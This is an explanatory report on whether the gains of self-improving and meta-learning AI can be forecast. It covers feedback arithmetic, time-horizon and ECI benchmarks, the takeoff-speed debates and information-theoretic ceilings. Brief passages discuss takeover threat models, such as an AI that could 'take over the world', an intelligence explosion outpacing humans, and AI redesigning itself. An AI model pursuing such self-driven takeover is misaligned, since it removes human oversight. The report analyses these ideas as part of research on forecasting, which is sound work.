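# How predictable are the gains of self-improving and meta-learning AI systems?

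## What self-improving and meta-learning systems are, and what it means to predict them

A self-improving AI system is one whose outputs help make it or its successor more capable. Meta-learning means training a system to get better at learning new tasks. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". In 1987 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed programs that evolve better ways of evolving programs. For a long time, the AI that people used relied little on either idea. By mid-2026, according to *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude was writing 80% of the company's code, up from under 5% before the company previewed its coding tool, Claude Code.

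Whether anyone can forecast the gains from such feedback therefore matters in practice. Two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, explain that it studies the question because judgements of risk depend partly on how capable future systems will be.

### The inner loop and the outer loop

In ordinary training, a program repeatedly measures a neural network's error, works out which way to move each weight (an adjustable number in the network) to reduce that error, and moves it a little. A person has usually chosen the rule for how far to move each weight. Meta-learning adds an outer loop that changes how this inner loop learns a task.

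An example with one weight shows the mechanism. Each training step multiplies the weight's distance from its best value by (1 − *sh*), where *s* is the step size and *h* measures how sharply the error curve bends on that task. In this example, *h* is 1 on some tasks and 4 on others. With *s* = 0.1, ten steps leave 35% of the original distance on the gently curved tasks and 0.6% on the sharply curved ones. The outer loop tries other values of *s*, runs ten steps on both kinds of task for each, and keeps the value that makes the larger of the two remaining percentages smallest. That value is *s* = 0.4, which leaves 0.6% on both.

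This gain carries over to every new task in the family. But on a task with *h* = 6, each step of the tuned rule multiplies the distance by −1.4, so the weight overshoots further every time and never settles. With the old, slower rule, it would have settled. Practical systems replace the single number *s* with something more complex, often a small neural network that takes in the recent history of errors and outputs the next change to each weight. These systems may also fail on tasks outside the family that shaped them.

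### Five kinds of system

Self-improving systems differ in how much of the AI development process their improvement loop can change. Systems that learn a training rule, like the one above, can change the least. Their outer loop changes only the rule for updating the model's weights, and people decide everything else.

In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Self-play is a variant in which the opponent is a copy of the model, so the opponent improves as the model does. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way in 2017. A self-play system generates its own training experience, but its learning rule stays fixed. Language models now train by reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic scoring, and supplying those tasks has become an industry. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) cites figures showing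 that nearly half of the new model-training projects at the data company Scale AI involved such tasks by February 2026.

A model can also train on its own outputs. It writes many solutions, a verifier rejects the bad ones, and the model trains on the rest in the next round. The verifier may be a test suite, a proof checker or the model itself. Its accuracy matters a lot because the model will train on any mistake it misses.

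Agents that rewrite their own code go further. An agent is a model inside a program that lets it use tools and act over many steps, and these agents edit that program's prompts, tools and search method. Their theoretical precursor is Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which can change any part of itself once it has proved that the change helps. Working systems generally test a change instead of proving that it helps.

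The broadest kind of self-improving system is a laboratory that uses its models to build their successors, because the system includes the whole organisation, with its staff, models and computers. METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), staff told the evaluators that research there advances mainly with AI as an assistant. Fully autonomous contributions are still the smaller part, they said, but there are signs that these will soon matter more.

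Evidence is bound to be thinnest for the most consequential kind of system, because experiments get harder as reach grows. A researcher can rerun a learned training rule a thousand times with different settings, but a laboratory's history happens only once, with staff, compute and methods all changing together.

### When gains make further gains cheaper

The tuned step size in the example is a one-time improvement. A network trained with *s* = 0.4 learns faster, but it is no better at finding a still better *s*. Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, defines a stronger kind of improvement, which he calls "positive recursive gain". A round of improvement shows it when the system helped to produce its successor and the successor can make either a comparable further improvement with less work or a larger one with the same work and information. Recursive improvement requires such gains generation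 after generation, with the same evaluator and the same way of counting work throughout.

The definition specifies "comparable" improvements because a system that starts closer to a fixed target can reach it more easily without being any better at improving. Sunehag therefore scores each improvement against the system that produced it. The definition also limits how long gains of a fixed size can continue. If an improvement of a given size takes 1,000 computational steps at first, and each generation must need strictly fewer, the number of steps can fall at most 999 times. A longer run of recursive gains must at some point involve bigger improvements or different information.

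The criterion concerns efficiency, so a fast-rising curve is not enough to show that it is met. Progress can speed up in calendar time even as each comparable advance takes more work, because more people and machines join in or because work moves from slow humans to fast computers. Sunehag points to GitHub, the code-hosting site, which recorded 7.38 billion saved changes in September 2026, over five times the figure a year earlier. Testing a laboratory against the criterion would require counting the human and machine work behind each improvement. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list how companies divide their research spending between people, data and compute as one of the biggest unknowns.

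Other authors use "recursive self-improvement" differently. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies it to everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and includes cases where the gains fizzle out. Cunningham's survey, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), records a much narrower use by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, for whom it means an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Clark has separately described a "prosaic" version, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI labs. METR's researchers note that others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. People who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether the process has started. It has been going on for years under Ord's definition, but as of June 2026 it had not begun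 under Favaro and Clark's.

For technical purposes, Cunningham and colleagues replace the term with self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up while human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. This is different from full automation, because a laboratory with no human researchers could still slow down if ideas get harder to find quickly enough. Good overlooked that possibility when he wrote "unquestionably". Except when discussing an author's own definition, this report uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean self-improvement in which each gain also makes the next one easier or larger.

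### Three senses of "predictable"

A forecaster who calls such gains predictable may mean only that a smooth curve fits the existing data. A stronger claim is that the curve passes an extrapolation test, meaning that when it is fitted only to early or small runs, it also matches later or larger ones. The strongest claim is that the forecaster can say roughly when the curve will bend or jump, and by how much.

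The difference between fitting and extrapolating is easiest to see with a power law, a curve on which multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the result by another fixed factor. Researchers call fitted formulas of this general sort scaling laws when they relate performance to compute, data or number of tasks. Suppose a model makes errors on 40% of test questions after one unit of training compute, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error rate by 0.8. The exponent is then about −0.097, so 1% more compute removes roughly a thousandth of the remaining errors. Another curve could start the same way but never fall below 10%, perhaps because a tenth of the questions have faulty answer keys.

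| Units of compute | Error, pure power law | Error, with a floor of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 10 | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| 100 | 25.6% | 26.1% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 21.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 10.5% | 14.7% |

Someone with only the first three runs could fit either curve, since ordinary noise would hide a difference of half a point. At a million units the difference is over four points, and the floor, the level at which the process stops producing gains, has begun to limit improvement.

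For example, METR compared several curves for the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, using models released from 2019 to March 2025, and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a different reason for rejecting the S-shaped logistic curve. The left side of a logistic looks just like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling, and the early data could not locate a ceiling even if there were one.

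A discontinuity is a gain much larger than the earlier trend predicts. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted in Cunningham's survey, calls the extreme case "an overwhelming departure from prior trends". Stating the size of a discontinuity in years of earlier progress makes it comparable across fields. In the table's pure power law, for example, reaching an error rate of 16.4% takes 10,000 units of compute. If a new method reached it with 100 units, and compute had been growing tenfold every two years, the gain would equal four years of progress. This calculation needs an earlier trend, so no one can say how surprising a jump is when the earlier record is short or erratic.

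### How strong the feedback is

Feedback strength is how much one gain in capability adds to the next. For example, a system might improve in rounds, with its capability measured on a scale where each point is the same percentage improvement. The first round adds 10 points, and each later round adds a fixed multiple of the previous round's gain.

| Each gain, relative to the last | Total after 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
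|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 24.4 | 44.6 | 49.4 |
| 1.0 | 30.0 | 100 | 200 |
| 1.2 | 36.4 | 260 | 1,867 |

At a strength of 0.8, the total approaches 50 but never passes it. At 1.0 it climbs steadily, which on this scale means exponential growth, and at 1.2 it accelerates. After three rounds the totals are still fairly close, but small errors in the estimated strength greatly change the long-run result. A strength of 0.9 would raise the ceiling to 100, and 0.95 would raise it to 200.

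The arithmetic leaves out some things that a forecaster needs, including outside help. Suppose the first gain is 10 points and feedback alone would make each gain 0.8 times the last, but the laboratory also buys enough extra compute each round to add 2 points. Every gain is then 8 + 2 = 10 points. If the purchases stop adding points, the gains start to shrink, and a forecaster could not have seen this coming from the record of steady gains alone. This is why Cunningham and colleagues define acceleration with outside inputs held fixed, using an elasticity (a ratio of percentage changes) greater than one as the threshold. They also expect the strength of the feedback to change over time, since a shortage of compute, data or human judgement can weaken a loop that was briefly above the threshold.

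Counting in rounds also leaves out time. Ord stresses the length of each round, which he calls the generation time. If rounds at strength 1.2 also take 1.2 times as long as the last, progress per month stays constant. If the first round takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into a year, and even constant gains of 10 points per round would add up to infinity, though nobody expects that literally. Ord concludes that capability can approach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero, and that explosive progress would probably end when rounds could get no shorter. The fixed ceiling at strength 0.8 also comes from counting in rounds. In the continuous equations that economists favour, feedback below the threshold slows growth without necessarily stopping it. In one of Ord's cases, capability keeps rising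 with the square of time.

### Two yardsticks: the time horizon and the ECI

Predicting gains in capability requires a scale to measure them on, and two scales dominate the debate. One is the time horizon, which comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025). METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance falls to one half. For OpenAI's o3 it was about 110 minutes.

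The figure describes how hard a task is, and an agent that succeeds usually finishes much faster than the human did. The agent's chance of success on a particular task of that length can also be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

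Time-horizon estimates are only modestly precise. A METR note (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The note also puts horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower than for software. The tasks are self-contained, clearly specified and automatically scored. They involve no colleagues and require little background knowledge.

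Critics think this last point discredits the benchmark. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph* (2026), objects to contrived tasks and to a small, biased sample of human testers, and concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing of substance. For forecasting, though, the type of error matters. If clean tasks inflate every model's time horizon by the same factor, the horizons are too long but their growth rate is still right, and METR's author defends the growth rate as the result that counts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) is a more serious challenge to forecasts because it disputes the growth rate. It contends that data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI show much shorter horizons on real work, and that the gap between these and the benchmark's horizons widens each month.

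The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many benchmarks into one number. It grew out of a method by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and the research organisation Epoch AI maintains it. Every model gets a capability *C*, and every benchmark gets a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the values that best fit all known scores together, and overlaps between benchmarks let it compare models that never took the same test. Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, pinned so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sits at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Release dates and compute play no part in the fit, so any regular trend over time is a finding and not an assumption.

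The slope helps to explain why a steady gain in capability can look like a jump when only one benchmark is used. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, two tests have the same difficulty but different slopes. As a model's capability score rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on the test with the shallow slope and from 25% to 72% on the steep one.

The ECI doesn't show how a model's abilities vary across different kinds of tasks. A model that excels in one specialty may rank low, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes, and developers can tune models to the benchmarks or publish only favorable scores. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than predicted on one involving images.

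Capability scores and time horizons agree rather well. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from their capability scores to time horizons using about 60% of the models, and it accounted for 85% of the variation in the remaining 40%. They split the models at random instead of holding back the newest, so this tests the fit on unseen models but not extrapolation to later ones. The two measures are also less independent than they look, because both rely on tasks that a machine can grade, and METR observes that any such task can become training material. A self-improvement loop that ran on these tasks could raise both scores while work that is harder to grade improved more slowly.

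## Two views on which gains can be forecast: steady curves and ceilings

Past gains help predict future ones only if the process that produced them continues. Some writers expect AI progress to stay on its existing curve even as AI does more of the work of improving AI, because tools have always helped people build better tools. Others expect the gains from self-improving loops to level off, for reasons a forecaster could identify in advance.

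### Many small advances

The first view took shape in late 2008, when Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. Hanson started from ordinary tools. People use one type of tool to improve another, and these improvements often form loops. When the loops are short and the tools help each other a lot, a whole set of tools can improve quickly, which Hanson calls a storm of mutual improvement. He says most such storms soon end, and he counts no more than three in human history that changed the growth rate of the world economy.

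Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could show a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It seemed the small group most likely to pull ahead of everyone else by improving its own tools, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson's explanation is that useful tools require "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ideas, and that these small insights usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

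One team's failure is weak evidence, because with Engelbart's tools, human programmers still had to make every improvement. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson grants that an AI able to change its own design would be something new, but he argues from a base rate. Dozens of factors that affect growth have come and gone over the last few million years, but overall growth jumped suddenly and stayed high only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He concludes that one more factor probably won't cause a fourth jump. Hanson calls this kind of evidence useful but weak. Three events give little basis for predicting when another will come, and they also show that very long trends sometimes break.

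In 2014, Hanson argued on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that intelligence is an average over many mental tasks, each of which draws on many well-made modules, so there is no single place to improve it. Better software does help programmers write better software, he wrote, but it helps the rest of the world nearly as much as it helps any one project, so everyone speeds up and no project runs away. In a passage quoted in *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, he adds that a runaway would require innovation to be much lumpier than it has been in tools, computers or machine learning, with most of the progress coming from a few huge advances. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he wrote that the scenario has to assume a way of improving that is far faster than any before it, works across a very wide range of tasks, and keeps working over many orders of magnitude.

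Some parts of this account have held up better than others since 2014. Hanson thought at the time that software might rival human abilities "in centuries", which now looks far too slow. Language models also handle a huge range of tasks with one general design, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a capable system needs thousands of separate innovations. But none of this required one project to outpace the rest of the world, so a forecast of smooth progress can be right even if it badly misjudges the speed.

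### The same gain from each doubling

*The Curve of Capability*, a post on the forum LessWrong from about 2010, argues that each doubling of inputs produces the same increase in capability. A chess program, for example, gains a roughly constant number of rating points each time its computing power doubles. Go took longer to fit this rule. Some of the strongest Go programs of the 1990s relied on hand-coded knowledge and gained nothing from faster processors. Then Monte Carlo tree search, a method that could use extra computing power, put Go on the same kind of curve as chess. The post treats this as support for the rule, but anyone who had forecast from the 1990s programs that faster processors would not improve Go play would have been wrong.

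The post's account of feedback matters more for self-improving AI. Engineers use each generation of computers to design the next, so the chip industry has long been a self-improving system. According to the post, it grew steadily rather than explosively because designing each generation in a given time takes twice as much computing power as designing the last. Computers that are twice as fast therefore take just as long to do the work. On this account, the trend already includes the effect of feedback, so a forecaster can extend it without making a separate allowance.

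That works only if the two factors cancel. Suppose speed doubles each generation but the design work grows only 1.8 times. Each generation then takes 10% less time than the last, and if the first takes two years, infinitely many generations would fit into twenty years. If the design work instead grows 2.2 times, each generation takes 10% longer than the last. The post gives no reason to expect the factors to match exactly.

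The author allows one exception to this rule. Over five or six million years, the brains of human ancestors roughly tripled in size, and the resulting species took over the world. In the author's view, the ancestral brain was already superb at perception, movement and social reasoning but lacked symbolic thought, so adding it put the other abilities to new use. The author thought AI could not repeat this, because researchers had neglected no promising area for long. That seems less safe to assume now, because AI is still far weaker at visual computer use than at software, by METR's measurements. A system that uneven might gain a lot from fixing one weakness.

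New algorithms can also break the rule, so a forecast based only on computing power can miss large gains. One of the first replies under the post gave the example of RSA-129, a 129-digit number that cryptographers published as a factoring challenge. Early estimates were that factoring it would take hundreds of years, even with steadily faster computers. It was factored within two decades because mathematicians found much better methods.

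### Weaker versions first

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a different case for continuity in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), an essay that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated at length. Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is nearly as useful. He applies the same reasoning to self-improvement, arguing that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it.

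Investment incentives lend the argument some support. If a developer could raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone would have had reason to raise half as much for an AI that merely transformed it. Christiano also argues that humans were an exception because evolution never selected chimpanzees for the ability to do science or build technology, so that ability could appear suddenly as a side effect. AI developers pursue usefulness directly, so it should rise more evenly.

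The same reasoning applies to AI taking over the work of improving AI. If AI were much faster than people at that work when it took over, it would have taken over sooner. The handover should therefore happen when the two are about equally fast, with no sudden jump in the pace of progress. Yudkowsky's main reply is that feedback just above the threshold of one behaves nothing like feedback just below it, even if the two systems look similar.

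Steady growth in this sense can still be fast. Christiano expects the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts the current doubling time at about 25 years. When Christiano wrote the essay, he gave a 30% chance that the one-year doubling would come first, and he raised it to between 40% and 50% in a later comment, found in *A slow takeoff might still look fast*.

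A simple model in that comment helps explain why he wavered. Suppose AI and human workers are perfect substitutes, human output stays at 100, and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300, taking the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that year began, AI output was only about 1, so the total almost doubled over those four years, from 101 to 200. A little growth in human output would complete the doubling, so Christiano's expectation just about holds.

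It fails if AI output grows fivefold every year. The economy then first doubles in a single year when AI output rises from 33 to 167, after growing by only a third over the previous four years. AI output follows a perfect exponential in both cases, so someone measuring it directly could have extended the trend years ahead, even though economic statistics would have given little warning.

### Curves that needed ever more researchers

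The main objection to the steady-curve view is that the famous steady curves all depended on growing research effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with results across industries, products and firms, and found that effort rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply. Their best-known example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips, which came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The 2017 working paper by Bloom and colleagues concludes more generally that exponential growth came from large increases in research effort, which offset the fall in productivity.

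As a rough calculation, if chip density doubled every two years for 45 years, it doubled about 22 times. If the research needed per doubling rose 18-fold over that time, each doubling took about 14% more research than the last. If the number of researchers had stayed at its early-1970s level, the same 45 years would have produced about 11 doublings, and the next one would have taken eight years. Engineers were using better computers to design chips the whole time, but that feedback was evidently too weak to sustain the trend alone.

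Defenders of the steady curve can reply that their view already accounts for inputs. *The Curve of Capability* attributes centuries of scientific progress to exponentially growing numbers of trained minds and ever more capable tools. On this reading, capability depends on inputs in a regular way, and progress follows a straight line over time only while inputs grow at a constant rate. AI that does research is another input. If it adds labour faster than research gets harder, progress speeds up, but the relationship between capability and inputs stays the same.

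This reply is sound, but it makes the view much less useful for forecasting dates. A forecaster must also predict the inputs, and the supply of AI labour depends on the capability being forecast. Forecasters also have no settled way to convert an AI agent's work into researcher-hours. As long as hiring and compute purchases drive most of the growth, extending the old trend may work well enough. Once AI labour drives most of it, the forecast depends on how strongly gains in capability lead to further gains, and the old trend provides little evidence of that.

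### What a closed loop can learn

The ceiling view has its own theoretical argument, which starts from the data-processing inequality. This theorem of information theory concerns an unknown mechanism *M*, the available data *X*, and an output *Y* computed from *X* alone. It holds that

I(*M*; *Y*) ≤ I(*M*; *X*),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. No amount of processing can make the output more informative about the mechanism than the data already was. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), a paper sceptical of self-improvement, concludes that a fixed computation cannot manufacture information about the outside world from nothing.

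For example, a model trained on 100 tosses of a fair coin, 58 of which came up heads, estimates the chance of heads at 58%. It then generates a million tosses from that estimate and trains on them. About 58% of these are heads, so they support the model's estimate without bringing it any closer to the true 50%.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, apply similar reasoning to language models that write their own questions and answers. After each round, they fit a small language model to that round's text and measure how much harder the next round's text is for it to predict. A difference of zero suggests that the next round's text contains no new patterns. In a 15-round run, the measure reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. The measure can't distinguish useful novelty from nonsense, because a round full of strange mistakes would also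 be hard to predict.

The theorem is correct, but it is too narrow to support the sceptics' case against self-improvement. The number 8,051, for example, fully determines its factors, 83 and 97, so a model that cannot find them needs more computation, not outside information. Checking factors is easier than finding them, so a model that can multiply can guess pairs of numbers, check each guess, and train on the ones that work. Over many such problems, it may learn to find factors that it could not find before.

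Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) develop this reply formally in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. One of their examples is AlphaZero, which learned from the rules of its games without human data. The rules and the learning algorithm are both short, so by the classical measures the trained network contains almost no information beyond them. Yet the network is large and plays better than any person. Finzi and colleagues trace the puzzle to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power, and so could work out perfect play from the rules and would have nothing to learn. An observer with limited computing power has to learn patterns instead, and playing games generates them.

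They call this learnable structure "epiplexity". A rough estimate of it is the area between a model's training loss curve, which records its falling prediction error, and the final loss. By this measure, computation can create information. They also caution that epiplexity does not guarantee better performance on any particular new task, so a loop could keep producing structure that has no practical use.

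Even *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* acknowledges that deeper search can reveal consequences already implicit in fixed data, and that observation, experiment or independent verification can add new information. The no-new-information argument is therefore strongest when applied to closed-loop systems meant to learn facts about the world. In mathematics, programming and games, the limit is more likely to come from the verifier or the computation required for search.

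The verifier's limit is easy to underestimate. In the system Wang and colleagues studied, the model answers each question several times and treats its most common answer as correct, so its consistent mistakes become training targets. An outside verifier with a low error rate can also fail when problems get hard. The table shows the percentage of passed answers that are right, assuming the verifier passes every right answer and a small share of wrong ones.

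| Share of the model's attempts that are right | Verifier passes 1% of wrong answers | Verifier passes 5% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 83% |
| 2% | 67% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 2% |

With the same verifier, the training data goes from nearly all correct to mostly wrong as the problems get harder. With a proof checker that almost never errs, this happens only on far harder problems. But the checker can only check proofs that the model writes, and for some problems the model is so unlikely to find a solution that no practical number of attempts would produce one.

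### Losses along the way

The information argument hardly applies to a laboratory, which is not a closed loop because its staff run experiments, collect new data and watch how people use its models. For laboratories, the case for a slowdown rests on rising difficulty and friction. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues that as AI gets better at research, the effort needed for the next improvement probably grows too, and the feedback may converge. The findings of Bloom and colleagues support this, but they don't show a strict ceiling, because in the chip calculation with a fixed workforce the doublings get slower and slower but never stop.

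The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes the argument from friction in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He writes that recursive self-improvement will take off only if models can keep improving themselves, each generation brings bigger improvements than the last, and the loop doesn't lose efficiency. Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to AI development and expects them to automate much of the engineering and basic research, but he doubts that the other conditions will hold.

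One reason is that the research AI can automate is narrow. Agents are good at lowering a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but a lower number does not reliably mean a more useful model. Building a leading model means improving many things at once without making others worse, and Lambert thinks that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance. AutoML, an earlier field that tried to automate the choice of model designs and settings, attracted great excitement during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but it never changed his job.

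Lambert also expects diminishing returns from adding more agents. A researcher gains a great deal from three or four agents working in parallel, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks for them every day. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar ideas. To illustrate the limit he uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share *p* of the work can be split among *n* workers, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

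1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*).

If 90% of the work can be divided among agents, ten agents make the job about five times faster, a hundred make it nine times faster, and no number of agents can make it more than ten times faster. Competition for compute inside each company also causes delay, though Lambert considers this minor.

These frictions are real, but Amdahl's law limits speed, not capability, and research that ran ten times faster would still be a dramatic change. The limit also rises as models learn to do more of the remaining work. If the divisible share of the work grows from 90% to 99%, the maximum speedup goes from ten times to a hundred. Lambert's case therefore depends on humans continuing to do the last few percent for a long time. He thinks they will, because the best researchers' intuition is the hardest part to automate, but he supports this with experience rather than measurements.

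He forecasts that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. This is hard to check without a specified scale for measuring progress. For example, the exponential growth that METR found in time horizons is compatible with a straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### Results that would count against each view

If gains follow steady curves, a curve fitted to total inputs should accurately predict later gains, even through the years when AI takes over most of the research. Weaker versions of each important ability should appear well before strong ones, and rival laboratories should stay fairly close together. A gain worth several years of earlier progress, with no matching rise in inputs, would be strong evidence against this view. So would a laboratory that pulled far ahead of its rivals mainly because of research done by its own models.

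The scale for measuring progress has to be fixed in advance, or almost any history can look smooth. Nuclear explosives, for example, contain about a million times more energy per kilogram than chemical ones, an enormous discontinuity. But *The Curve of Capability* argues that their effects were continuous, because the atomic bomb killed 90,000 to 166,000 people at Hiroshima and a single night of firebombing had already killed over 100,000 in Tokyo. Christiano, by contrast, treats nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his rule that weaker versions come first.

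If the ceiling view is right, a loop with a fixed verifier and no new data should flatten, then improve again when someone supplies a better verifier or new information. The renewed improvement would be better evidence for this view than the flattening, because a loop might also flatten for other reasons, such as a badly chosen step size. If a loop kept improving for dozens of rounds under fixed conditions, on tests that its verifier did not grade, that would be strong evidence against a nearby ceiling. It would not rule out a distant one, so a forecaster who predicts a ceiling should also state its level.

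Self-sustaining acceleration across a whole laboratory would be the strongest evidence against Lambert's view. Staff and compute have both been growing quickly, so any test has to estimate how much of the progress is due to that growth.

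## The view that gains compound and break the trend

Most of the evidence for steady curves comes from times when people did the improving and their brains stayed much the same. A third group of writers expects those curves to break once AI does the improving, because each gain will then change the improver as well as the product. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces this idea to 1959, when Good suggested having a capable enough machine design a better one.

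### Good's argument and its missing premise

The famous version is that of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine could therefore design better machines than people can, including some better than itself.
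4. Those machines would be better designers still, so the process would repeat.
5. There would therefore be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 is fairly safe if people designed the first machine, since a better designer can presumably improve on their work. But step 5 does not follow from the other four. Each machine might beat the last by a smaller margin, or take longer to design. Good's argument needs another, unstated premise that the gains from better designers outpace the growing difficulty of design.

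In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) calls a version of this premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He lists three ways it could fail: intelligence might have an upper limit, more intelligent systems might not be better designers, or returns might diminish. In his example of diminishing returns, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on, for a total of only about 21%. But the thesis doesn't have to hold forever for the total gain to be large, since a hundred successive gains of 10% would multiply the starting level almost 14,000 times.

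Chalmers also shows that the argument does not require a single measure of intelligence, only some ability, such as programming, that helps to build systems with more of the same ability. Other abilities explode only if they rise along with it. An explosion in programming might therefore barely improve skills that depend on something else.

*Against the singularity hypothesis* argues that the growth assumptions behind singularity arguments are scientifically implausible and that Chalmers's defence is inadequate. The rise in research effort that Bloom and colleagues measured partly supports this objection.

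In an earlier essay, Good (1962) came closest to defending the missing premise. He guessed that a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times as much as one with that of a small lizard, but that reaching the level of a baby Newton would add only a small percentage. People could then educate the machine, explain its construction to it and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. His guess about cost assumes that someone already has the design, and finding a design better than Newton's brain could still be very hard.

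Yudkowsky (2008), in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, concludes from evolution that the search for better brains met no diminishing returns, at least up to the human level. Natural selection worked on brains with roughly constant force, yet going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. This record covers a single lineage and stops where an intelligence explosion would begin. Yudkowsky also allows that selection for better brains may have grown stronger in the last few million years, which could have hidden that brains were becoming harder to improve.

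### A curve measured with a fixed improver

Yudkowsky's central argument is that the growth curve of technology shows what people achieved with nearly fixed brains. Evolution produced the human brain and has barely changed it in the last ten thousand years. Over that time, people developed technology at a roughly exponential rate. Knowledge led to more knowledge, and farming and science raised the pace, but nobody could use these gains to rewrite the brain's own circuits.

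An AI that finds a better way to store and recall memories might be able to use it in its own thinking, and so approach the next problem with a better mind. If brains that stayed the same already produced exponential growth, minds that improve should produce faster growth, unless the problems get harder at a matching rate.

Yudkowsky compares the change to reinvesting interest. A $100 bond paying 10% a year earns $500 over fifty years if the owner spends the interest, and over $11,600 if the owner uses it to buy more bonds. The interest rate is the same in both cases, but earnings without reinvestment would be a poor guide to earnings with it.

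*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) applies a similar warning from economics, the Lucas critique, to AI. Economists had measured a trade-off between inflation and unemployment while the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank let inflation rise to reduce unemployment, employers and workers began to expect higher inflation, and the trade-off shifted. Robert Lucas concluded in 1976 that forecasters should model the causes of a curve if those causes are about to change.

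Yudkowsky once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why his chart extended Moore's Law unchanged past the point where a $1,000 computer would have a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. He seemed to suggest that chips might get harder to improve just as fast as their designers got better. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match. *The Curve of Capability* relies on the same coincidence.

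### Engineers who run on their own chips

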